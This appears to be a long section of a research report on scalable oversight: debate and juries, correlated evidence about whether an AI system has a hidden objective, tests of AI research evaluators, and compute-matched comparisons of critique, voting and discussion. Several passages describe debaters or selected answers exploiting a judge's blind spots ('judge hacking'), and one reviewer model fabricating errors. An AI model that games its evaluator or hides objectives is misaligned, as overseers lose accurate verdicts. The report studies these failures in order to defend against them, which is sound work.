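A debater trained to win has an incentive to look for a judge's errors. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that if a judge makes systematic errors, debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy, and says that it helps when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated but can amplify errors they share.

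A jury that decides by majority protects against misleading arguments that work on a minority of people, but it makes those that work on most people more effective. Suppose each juror is fooled independently of the others. If an argument has a 20% chance of fooling each juror, it will fool a majority of five 6% of the time. If it has a 60% chance, it will fool a majority of five 68% of the time and a majority of fifteen 79% of the time.

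The manipulations in the detective study may belong to the second group. Participants chose the manipulated side about 59% of the time. If each juror independently did the same, a jury of fifteen would choose it about three quarters of the time. A bigger jury could therefore make this problem worse, though the calculation is rough because some of the debates were surely more one-sided than others.

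Juries make judge hacking harder in one respect. A debater can exploit a single judge's quirks, such as a fondness for statistics, but if the jury changes from debate to debate, it has to find something that works on most people. Most people do share some weaknesses, and training might find them, but there should be fewer of these than of personal quirks. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar distinction between random noise, which a procedure can overcome by asking enough people, and systematic error, which needs separate protection.

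A funder could look for shared weaknesses by testing the jury on debates with known answers and examining the cases most jurors got wrong. If confident technical language usually misled them, for instance, the funder could have a separate model rewrite both sides in plain words instead of adding more jurors, who would probably have the same weakness.

### Sound evidence and too much confidence

Shared errors also matter when the judge combines several pieces of evidence. In their paper on automating AI safety research, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a developer that must decide whether its next AI system is safe to deploy. AI systems produce many studies, and the developer combines them into an overall estimate of how likely the new system is to be pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate can be badly overconfident even if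 no individual study is wrong.

Its example is a set of ten papers, each with some evidence that the new system has no hidden objective. Suppose the developer initially puts the probability of a hidden objective at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the papers are independent, together they favour safety by 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability falls to about 0.1%.

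But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. After reading them, the developer still thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the probability stays at 50%. The correct estimate is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%, which is roughly 50 times higher. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change this. Testing the theory itself could help much more. If that reduced the chance that it is false to 1%, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%.

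Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources. AI systems doing research may share training data and weights, human reviewers have biases in common, and studies borrow each other's methods and assumptions. Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may stay hidden until a more capable system breaks an assumption and many results fail at once.

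Bowkis and colleagues accept that human science has the same problem and makes progress anyway. But they think repeated testing usually corrects the errors, and a developer may not get a second chance after deploying a dangerous system. Their argument is therefore much stronger for deployment decisions than for the flagging proposal, where a mistaken verdict loses four months. Their claim that AI research will be more correlated than human research is also less certain. The findings about model judges support part of it, but those studies didn't measure how often human reviewers make the same mistakes.

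Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation doesn't answer the worry either, because it concerns judging one piece of work. A reviewer could judge all ten papers correctly and still misjudge what they show together. Asking an AI researcher to pick the few most important papers would make them easier to combine, but the developer would then have to trust that choice.

Debate splits a large claim into smaller ones, but Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-authored the original debate proposal, say that existing versions don't handle correlated probabilities well when they put the parts back together. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate may be a partial answer, because it limits how much errors in the sub-claims can affect the conclusion and doesn't appear to assume that the errors are independent. For the ten papers, that kind of limit would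 give the developer a possible error of around 10% instead of 0.1%. This avoids false confidence, but a developer that needs the risk to be below 1% would still have to find evidence that doesn't depend on the same theory.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI researchers on sets of related events to see whether they combine correlated evidence correctly. They also mention diagrams from safety engineering that show which pieces of evidence depend on each other. More simply, a funder can add a column to the judge's record for the assumption behind each piece of evidence.

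Suppose the flagging team reports four successful pilot studies, all on prompted lies. The judge should treat them as one piece of evidence about that kind of lie, with some reassurance that the result wasn't a fluke. If the team wants to claim that its method catches dishonesty in general, the funder would learn more from a single pilot on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than from a fifth study on prompted lies.

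## Testing an evaluator when there is no answer key

Nobody can mark an evaluator's verdict on the flagging proposal right or wrong, so a funder deciding whether to trust the evaluator has to test it indirectly. There are four main ways to do this.

| Test | What the funder does | What a good score shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Inserts known errors into sound work | It notices errors of that kind | Whether it notices the errors people really make |
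| Similar domain with hidden answers | Has it judge finished work without showing the results | It can predict results there | Whether the skill carries over |
| Agreement with experts | Compares its choices with specialists' choices | It could stand in for those specialists | Whether the specialists are right |
| Later outcomes | Records its verdicts and waits | It predicts whatever the outcome measures | What would have happened to rejected work |

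### Planting flaws

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in machine-learning papers that a leading conference had accepted:

1. A model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds. The new text has to fit its surroundings, and a reader must be able to detect the error from the paper alone.
3. A fresh copy of the model discards edits that announce the error or repeat a limitation the paper already admits.
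4. The model discards flaws that look too easy. It then searches the altered paper and discards any flaw it finds.
5. People check a sample of the remaining flaws.

GPT-5 wrote 9,154 flaws, and 468 remained after filtering. In the samples people checked, 97% of GPT-5's flaws and 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were real scientific errors.

Step 4 removes the flaws that were easy for a model to find, which makes the test harder and the score hard to interpret. GPT-5 did best of the five models tested, finding 39.1% of the remaining flaws when it could name ten passages per paper. It would probably find a larger share of an unfiltered set.

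Deleting text creates a different kind of flaw. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so Litvak made some later ones by removing information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In the flagging proposal, a funder could delete the sentence that reserves topics 9 to 12 for the final test. A good evaluator should then ask how the team will keep training and test topics apart.

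### Clean controls

As in a test of a red-teamer, the funder also needs clean controls, which are documents with no planted flaw, to see how the evaluator treats sound work. Litvak had none, and the more successful systems also tended to make more comments, so it isn't clear how many of those comments were false.

An unaltered document used as a control may still contain errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. The researchers checked 316 of these reports and confirmed 263 (83.2%), though most of the mistakes were minor. Counting every objection to a published paper as a false alarm would therefore penalise an evaluator for finding real mistakes. It is better to have specialists read the controls first, and to count a false alarm only when the evaluator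 reports a fatal flaw that isn't there.

The controls should also contain harmless edits, about as long as the planted flaws and written by the same model. Otherwise the evaluator could do well just by detecting edits.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an evaluator flags 70 of 100 documents with planted flaws and 20 of 100 clean ones. In the test, 70 of its 90 alarms are right, or 78%. But half the test documents are flawed, and in real use the share may be much lower. If one document in ten is flawed, 1,000 documents would give these results:

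| | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 |

Only 70 of the 250 alarms are right, or 28%. In general, if the evaluator catches a share r of flawed documents and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones, and a share b of all documents are flawed, the share of alarms that are right is

r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Catching every flaw would raise the share of flagged documents that are actually flawed from 28% to 36%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 44%. When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms makes the flags more reliable than catching the remaining flaws does. The evaluator is still useful, because only 4% of the documents it passes are flawed, compared with 10% of all documents. A funder could use it to decide which proposals to read closely, but shouldn't reject a proposal just because it was flagged.

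Published false-alarm rates often don't measure how many clean papers receive a false objection. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and also ran the AI reviewers on clean copies. They report the share of a reviewer's objections that were false. For their own system, Skepthical, this was 2.8% of 106 objections to 15 astrophysics papers, or about three false objections. If each was to a different paper, one clean paper in five received one.

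### How well current systems find errors

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used real errors that had led to corrections or retractions.

| Study | Errors | Best system | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
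| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight fields | GPT-5.5 in a reviewing program | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, mathematics and computer science | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 90% |

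Litvak's study included Claude Opus 4.8, but the others tested no model newer than GPT-5.5, so today's best models may well do better.

The prompt affects how many errors an evaluator catches almost as much as the model does. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on machine-learning papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11% of the errors when the prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and 51% when it was 978 lines of detailed instructions. A funder should therefore repeat the test after changing the prompt, just as it would after changing the model.

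### Planted flaws may be easier to find

A planted flaw usually conflicts with the rest of the paper, which the authors wrote to fit the original version. A natural error may run through the whole paper because the authors believed it, and it has also survived their own checks.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested one review system on planted and real errors. The system found more than 70% of the contradictions they had planted in papers' main claims. It found 16% of the real errors in withdrawn papers under a strict standard for matching the authors' retraction note, and 26% under a looser one. The gap probably exaggerates how much harder real errors are to find, because the system was built for machine learning while the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, and some retraction notes were too vague to match. But the editing used to plant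 contradictions does leave traces. In a sample of 50, human raters found that 34% didn't follow coherently from the surrounding sentences.

An evaluator looks better when the planted errors are crude. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of edits that reversed a sentence's meaning. When it had to check a large batch of papers, it found 2.8% of the planted errors and made up others in the same style, including a "telepathic squirrel".

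Real errors aren't always hard to find. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 errors that authors had acknowledged in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, and the best model found 21.1% of them. Jayaram and colleagues (2026) used only the mathematical errors from that collection. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these, and Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. Their grader was more lenient, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Collections of real errors are also biased, because they contain only errors that somebody has already noticed.

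### TASTE: comparing models with experts

Planted flaws test whether an evaluator can recognise a bad proposal, but a funder also has to choose between proposals with no obvious flaw. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 took 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship, worked out what questions might have motivated them, and then wrote new proposals. This produced 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

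The benchmark uses pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference is the label. One proposal had appeared in 40 of the original 166 pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, leaving 92 in total.

The human baseline came from researchers who scored the proposals without having discussed them with the person who set each label. Their scores agreed with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. Every other model was within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, but most models didn't benefit consistently.

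Two biases explain some of the errors. The first is position bias. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even after averaging over both orders. The second is a bias towards proposals that follow instructions. Under the guidelines given to both the researchers and the models, they were to judge the proposals themselves, not how well they answered the question. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations suggested that they had chosen based on fit to the question. Removing the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs.

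A funder could easily trigger the same bias by showing the evaluator a call for proposals. A team that repeats the call's wording might then beat a team with a better experiment.

### Testing the experts

The researchers' first scores were almost useless as labels. When two researchers who hadn't spoken to each other both preferred one proposal to another, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time. This table shows how agreement changed:

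| Scores used | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone didn't help, and filtering for confidence helped only a little. Combining them worked better, perhaps because people who had just heard an objection could better judge how confident to be. But the 68% comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons, so the filter mostly selected cases on which people could agree, rather than making the researchers agree more in general. With so few comparisons, the figure could easily be wrong by ten points.

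In recordings of the discussions, about a third of the disagreements came from misread proposals, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, all of which a colleague can correct. Another 44% came from different expectations about how an experiment would turn out, or different views on how much weight to give importance, novelty and practicality. A short conversation is less likely to settle these.

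A simple calculation shows why noisy labels are a problem. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% implies that p is about 0.62, so even a perfect judge would match a researcher's label only 62% of the time and could wrongly appear to have poor judgement. Agreement of 68% raises this limit to 80%, and 77% raises it to about 87%. (Cooper and colleagues made a similar allowance when they put the best possible score on LMCA at about 85.) Noise in the labels therefore doesn't explain most of Fable 5's shortfall.

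The calculation assumes that the researchers' mistakes are independent, but they may not be. All ten researchers came from two AI safety organisations, and one researcher set 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could lose a lot of points by disagreeing with that person. Before using expert labels to test an evaluator, a funder should check them with other experts, preferably including some from a different background, and report how many labels each expert supplied.

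A funder can also screen out poor judges without expert labels. *Auto-PRE* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives candidate judges three tests. The judge should make the same choice when two answers swap places. It should prefer a relevant answer to a better-written one that answers a slightly different question. It should also be more confident when one answer is clearly better than when the two are close. Panels chosen this way matched human preferences on summaries, questions and dialogues about as well as panels chosen using human labels. But as with other consistency tests, passing doesn't show that a judge can evaluate research.

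### Waiting for outcomes

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers make more comments on papers that turned out to be weaker. They compared highly cited, prize-winning or highly scored conference papers with rejected or low-scoring ones. The best system made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

This is encouraging, but the papers came from 2021 and 2022, so a model could have learned about the famous ones in training. The researchers also compared the best papers with the worst, which is much easier than choosing between two decent proposals.

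A funder can ensure that the model hasn't already seen the outcomes by recording its verdicts on new proposals and waiting for the results. To detect mistaken rejections too, the funder would have to pay for a few randomly chosen rejected proposals, even though some of them probably deserved rejection.

### When success carries over

Finished lie-detection projects can test an evaluator's forecasts about new topics, but not its view of what counts as dishonest, because the two tasks require different skills. Forecasting a result requires reading a design and working out what else could produce that result, while assessing a definition requires comparing cases and deciding what the concept is for.

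An evaluator can perform very differently on the same task in a neighbouring field. With the same detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 58% of planted citation errors in machine-learning papers but only 18% in astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is partly because the models know the machine-learning literature better, and partly because more of the errors in that field could be caught with general knowledge. GPT-5.5 depended on memory, whereas Skepthical always reads the cited papers, and its scores were much closer, at 53% and 47%.

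Skill at one task can also fail to carry over to another in the same field. GPT-5.5 caught 81% of planted errors in machine-learning papers, but the newer GPT-5.6 models were no better than chance at predicting which AI safety proposals researchers preferred. Finding errors and judging a project's promise seem to require different skills.

Success on a domain with answers is therefore better evidence about a domain without them when:

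- the evaluator has done well in several unlike domains, including some that nobody used while developing it;
- it still does well without any help that it won't have in the new domain, such as running a program;
- its reasons, and not only its verdicts, hold up when specialists read them.

The second condition is easy to test. If an evaluator of code becomes much less accurate when it can't run the code, its original score is weak evidence of how well it would judge a definition of dishonesty.

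Several findings would count against trusting the evaluator. Its accuracy might drop sharply between similar fields, or its verdicts in the new domain might change with the order or polish of the arguments. It might also miss invalid steps planted in philosophical arguments, a test Carlsmith suggested. If it does, high scores on code shouldn't reassure the funder. If it catches them, the funder has learned that it can spot invalid steps, but not that it can tell which of two valid arguments has the better premises.

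### A test plan for the flagging proposal

The funder writes down the following plan, including the pass marks, before running anything.

**Planted flaws.** Collect 100 past proposals for experiments on AI models, and have two specialists confirm that each has no fatal flaw. Make two copies of each. One gets a planted flaw, such as a difference in length between honest and dishonest answers, an overlap between training and test topics, or a missing description of how the team chose its examples. The other gets a harmless edit of similar length. The evaluator reads every copy in a fresh context. It catches a flaw only if it names the right one. *Pass mark: at least 70 of the 100 flaws caught, and at most 7 of the 100 controls wrongly flagged.*

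At those rates, 53% of alarms would be right if one proposal in ten had a fatal flaw, and 81% if three in ten did. The sample needs to be this large because a bad evaluator is more likely to pass a small test by chance. An evaluator that wrongly flags 12% of sound proposals has about an 8% chance of meeting the limit of 7 false alarms in 100 controls, but would have a 29% chance with 20 controls and a limit of 1.

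The funder can test the evaluator on 100 claims, half of which held up, from lie-detection projects that finished after the model's training cutoff. It can't reuse the 60 claims from its debate audit, because it used those to choose the judge. The evaluator passes if it gets at least 65 claims right, which someone guessing would do less than once in 500 attempts.

**Expert preferences.** Ask four specialists to compare proposals, discuss them in pairs and revise their scores, as in *TASTE*, until there are 100 pairs with confident labels. Specialists from the other discussion pair must agree with at least 70 of the labels. If they don't, the labels are too noisy and the funder can't draw a conclusion about the evaluator. *Pass mark: at least 65 matches, averaged over both orders.*

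The last test takes a lot of researchers' time. At the rate planned for *TASTE*, scoring and discussing the 135 proposals would have taken about 90 hours, and the exercise produced only 92 usable pairs. For a single four-month project, having specialists read the proposal would take less time. The plan makes sense for a funder that expects to use the evaluator on dozens of proposals.

An evaluator that passes the first two tests can screen proposals for design flaws and roughly forecast whether a claim will hold up. It also needs to pass the third before it ranks proposals. None of the tests covers what counts as dishonesty, so a person should still decide that.

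If the evaluator fails and the funder rewrites its prompt, the next test needs new flaws and new claims. Otherwise the evaluator may pass only because the funder wrote the new prompt with the old mistakes in mind.

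## Criticism compared with a single attempt at equal cost

An evaluator can pass all of these tests and still be a poor use of money. Suppose the flagging team has a model draft a plan for its experiment, then criticise and rewrite the plan three times, which takes seven calls to the model. If the last version is better than the first, the criticism may have helped, but the team might have done just as well by asking for seven separate drafts and keeping the best, or by letting the model think for longer before writing. Mirzaei (2026) argues in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that the fair comparison gives the simpler method the same budget.

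Many comparisons of criticism with a single attempt don't give both the same amount of compute. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent LLM Output Quality Through Adversarial Critique*, Kalra and Gupta had a small model write research proposals. An AI judge gave the proposals an average of 4.00 out of 5 when the model wrote each in a single call, and 4.20 after three rounds of criticism and revision. The criticised proposals took about seven times as many calls, and the averages cover only five prompts.

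*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for comparing methods with unequal budgets. A win for the elaborate method counts only if the simple method had at least as large a budget, and a loss counts only if the simple method's budget was no larger. The paper audits nine studies of systems in which several models work together. The group beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times.

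### Models that correct themselves

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. According to *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), Self-Refine brought large gains on tasks where quality is a matter of preference, such as writing dialogue, but almost none in mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often made their reasoning worse when they tried to correct it without being told whether it was right. In Mirzaei's summary, many of the gains others had reported came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising.

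A formula that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives for groups of models shows why this matters so much. Suppose a share p of the answers are right to begin with, and a revision corrects a share g of the wrong ones and spoils a share h of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p) × g − p × h

If revision corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers (g = 0.3) and spoils 20% of its right ones (h = 0.2), it helps only a model that starts below 60% accuracy. A model that starts at 70% loses 5 percentage points. If somebody with an answer key stops the model from revising answers that are already right, h becomes 0 and the same model gains 9 points, but a research proposal has no answer key.

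Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, mostly gained little from correcting their own answers in a study by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025). *RefineBench* tested them on 1,000 problems, including law essays, humanities questions and mathematics. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten. Over five turns, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. Some gains were larger, such as 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 in law.

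When the researchers showed Gemini the checklist, its score rose to 75.8%. So the model could fix most of the flaws but had failed to identify them without the checklist. This is encouraging for criticism, because finding flaws is the critic's job. But the checklist was also the scoring key, and a real critic has to work out what matters without it. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may find more of their own mistakes.

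*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared revision with fresh attempts on 30 competition mathematics problems, which *RefineBench* did not do. Separate attempts worked better than successive revisions. Among the revisions, the instruction "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found.

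Mirzaei compared seven methods with repeated sampling, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. The test used small models and counted every token they wrote, including critiques. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. In ten of them, the method was reliably worse, and in all ten the model inspected its own work. Even with the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, rewriting scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than repeated sampling.

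*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not match the total computation. They had a small model write eight solutions to each problem, refine each one four times and then take a majority vote. This scored 58.0% on one mathematics test, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrefined solutions. Each refinement took three calls, so the refined version used 104 calls and the plain vote used 8. Most of the gain also remained when they removed the critique and let the model simply rewrite its work, which scored 55.6%.

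### Discussion is not judged debate

Researchers use the word "debate" for two different procedures. In the judged debates of earlier sections, two models argue opposing sides and a separate judge decides. In a group discussion, usually called multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. No model has to attack another's answer, and there is no judge. Evidence against group discussion is therefore only weak evidence against judged debate.

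The natural comparison for a discussion among models is a vote without one. *Debate or Vote* (2025) concludes that voting accounts for most of the gains credited to discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated from its results that single answers were right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five answers 74.7%, and the same five models after discussion 71.5%. The vote used the answers the models wrote before the discussion, so the discussion took extra computation and made the result worse. A comparison with single answers alone would have shown a gain of 4.5 points.

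Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a larger test with 23 open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, writing nine answers in all. The test compared this discussion with a vote among nine independent answers.

| Task | Single answer | Discussion | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
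| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference between discussion and voting on common-sense questions is statistically significant. But the discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the models had to read each other's answers as well as write their own. For K models and T rounds, with each model reading only the others' latest answers, a discussion costs as much as

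KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If r is 0.75, three models discussing for three rounds cost as much as 18 attempts, so a vote among nine has only half the budget.

Other tests mostly gave similar results. In Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), *The Cost of Consensus*, discussion among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction by each model alone, and was no more accurate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for discussion over voting, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *MADIAVE* (2025) is a clearer exception. It had two copies of GPT-4o infer product attributes that the description did not state. They were right 87.91% of the time after discussion, compared with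 86.69% for a vote that used the same number of calls. The calls in a discussion are longer, though, so the budgets were not quite equal.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. If one model can read everything, messages derived from the same material can't contain any more information about the answer. The argument assumes an ideal reader, but real models overlook things that a message could point out. It also doesn't apply when the models start with different evidence, which fits the earlier finding that judged debate helped most when it supplied information the judge lacked.

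Some of the losses may come from faulty experiments. Ferreira and colleagues first found discussion 1.84 points behind voting, but long discussions had overflowed some models' memory limits and caused blank answers. Fixing this reduced the gap to 0.06 points. Most of these tests also used small models on questions with short answers, so they are weak evidence of how today's best models would discuss a research plan.

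### Why nobody can count votes on a plan

Voting works only if answers can match. Ten copies of a model may agree that the flagging proposal needs 14 test topics, but if each copy writes its own proposal, all ten will differ and each proposal will get one vote. The team can put narrow parts of the plan, such as a calculation, to a vote. It could also ask the ten copies whether a model that repeats a learned falsehood is dishonest, but the vote would only show which answer the model gives most often.

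Ferreira and colleagues had models write short biographies. When they pooled the claims from nine independent biographies, 64.6% of the checkable claims were correct, compared with 55.6% after discussion. This suggests that reading each other's drafts didn't make the models more accurate. However, someone would still have to turn the pooled claims into a biography.

For work like this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a multi-round system with several independent drafts followed by one call that reads them all and chooses or combines them. The model making that call acts as a judge and has a judge's weaknesses. Mirzaei tested this kind of choice by having a model pick the best of its own eight solutions, then comparing that method with taking the most common answer among the eight. On two mathematics tests, taking the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher for the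 smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher for the largest, which could be chance. A more capable model may therefore choose well enough among plans, where there is no most common answer to take.

### Keeping the answer that survives its worst critique

Drawing n attempts and keeping the one that the judge scores highest is called best-of-n. Its weakness is that it rewards judge hacking. Adding a critic changes what the judge scores. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after reading critique c, the rule is to keep the answer with the highest value of

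min over c of J(a, c)

In words, score each answer after its most damaging critique, then pick the highest score. Suppose the team has three drafts of its test plan:

| Draft | Judge's score alone | Score after the worst critique |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Without criticism, the judge picks A. Perhaps A is well written but lets a rule about answer length pass the test, and its score drops sharply once a critic mentions this. B has only small problems, so criticism lowers its score only a little and the judge picks B instead.

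The rule also has a weakness, because a persuasive false objection can get a good draft rejected. Averaging over critiques reduces the effect of any one objection. If four critiques leave A at 0.85, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.30, and B at 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65, A narrowly wins with an average of 0.70 against about 0.69. Choosing A is right if the objection behind the 0.30 was false but wrong if that critique was the only one to find a fatal flaw, and an auditor can check which is the case.

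### The Arcadia experiment

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a way to train models, tested this kind of selection on 28 questions. They were programming problems, grid puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The researchers chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only some of the time, then built a large pool of arguments for each:

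1. Sonnet writes 50 solutions.
2. For each solution, it writes 50 critiques, all arguing that the solution is wrong.
3. For each critique, it writes 20 rebuttals.
4. A weaker open model reads the material and gives the probability that the solution is right.

From this pool, the researchers could calculate the effect of any smaller n without generating anything new. If solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N) by the judge's score, best-of-n picks the one with rank k with probability

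(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-ranked solution is chosen 18% of the time. As n increases, the choice depends more on the judge's score. The researchers then measured how often the chosen solution was correct.

On the programming problems, selecting more strongly on the judge's score alone made the chosen solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Selection alone produced this judge hacking, without Sonnet trying to mislead the judge. Adding a critic largely fixed this, making the chosen solutions less convincing on average but more often correct. A rebuttal further raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

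Picking the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference. This doesn't show that a single ordinary critique is enough, because the version without selection averaged each solution's score over all its critiques, which smooths out the judge's random errors. According to a follow-up comment on the post, this averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added almost nothing except on programming problems with rebuttals. The samples were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from selection.

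On some questions, the strongest critiques did better because they included a counterexample. In one question, the solution used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. A weak critique made an arithmetic error on a small case, so the formula seemed correct there. It still claimed that the formula was wrong in general but gave no counterexample, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. A strong critique used the same case, in which two points are joined to a centre, and stated that the answer was 4, not the 6 given by the formula. The judge's score fell to 0.

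But the right answer is 5. The first step always reaches one of the two points. After that, each trip back through the centre takes two steps and reaches the other point half the time, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The critic was right that the formula is wrong but made an arithmetic error, and the judge was completely persuaded anyway. A short program would have caught both errors.

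The researchers also checked whether debate helped only because it used more tokens. Before Sonnet wrote a solution, they let it think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but longer thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

This control matches only the length of one exchange, not the total compute used to score each solution against dozens of critiques and hundreds of rebuttals. By the rule in *PACE*, debate's loss on Lean is therefore more informative than its two wins. The wins show that critiques contain something that equally long private reasoning doesn't reliably supply, but they don't show that critiques are the best use of the total compute.

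That budget was roughly 52,500 calls and $500 per question, plus about $3 for the judge. Most of it went to the rebuttals and to being able to study many settings at once, so a practical version would cost far less. A funder deciding on four months of work might be willing to spend $500, but scoring 10,000 training examples at that price would cost $5 million.

### How to spend a fixed budget

Longer thinking is the best option to try first when the work is one long chain of dependent steps, as in a proof or a power calculation. It needs no judge, so there is no risk of a judge being misled. However, the model may keep relying on a wrong assumption it started with.

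More attempts are the better choice when separate attempts can produce matching answers or a program can check the answers. They help less when they resemble each other. In Bilal and colleagues' experiment, going from 2 to 32 solutions to a set of competition problems raised the average number of distinct approaches only from about 1.2 to 2.5. Thirty drafts of a research plan from one model may likewise contain only a few different plans.

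Criticism makes the most sense when a vote can't settle the answer and the critic has something the generator lacked, such as a cited paper, the results of running a program, or another model's knowledge. A single critique brought most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' debates, so a second independent critique is probably worth more than a long exchange about the first. Extra criticism is hard to justify if the judge can't tell a sound objection from a false one, or if it multiplies the cost several times for a small gain, as it did when Qiu and Gill's system repaired software.

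The flagging team could compare these options on its own work. Suppose it can make 20 calls of similar length for each plan. It could write four drafts, obtain three critiques of each and have a judge score each draft with its critiques (4 + 12 + 4 = 20 calls). Alternatively, it could write 19 drafts and use one call to choose among them. If specialists who don't know which plan is which prefer the one chosen using critiques on at least 20 of 30 past projects, the criticism is probably worth the calls it uses, because that result would occur only about 5% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Otherwise, the team should use those calls to write more drafts.

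## Training a model against a synthetic evaluator

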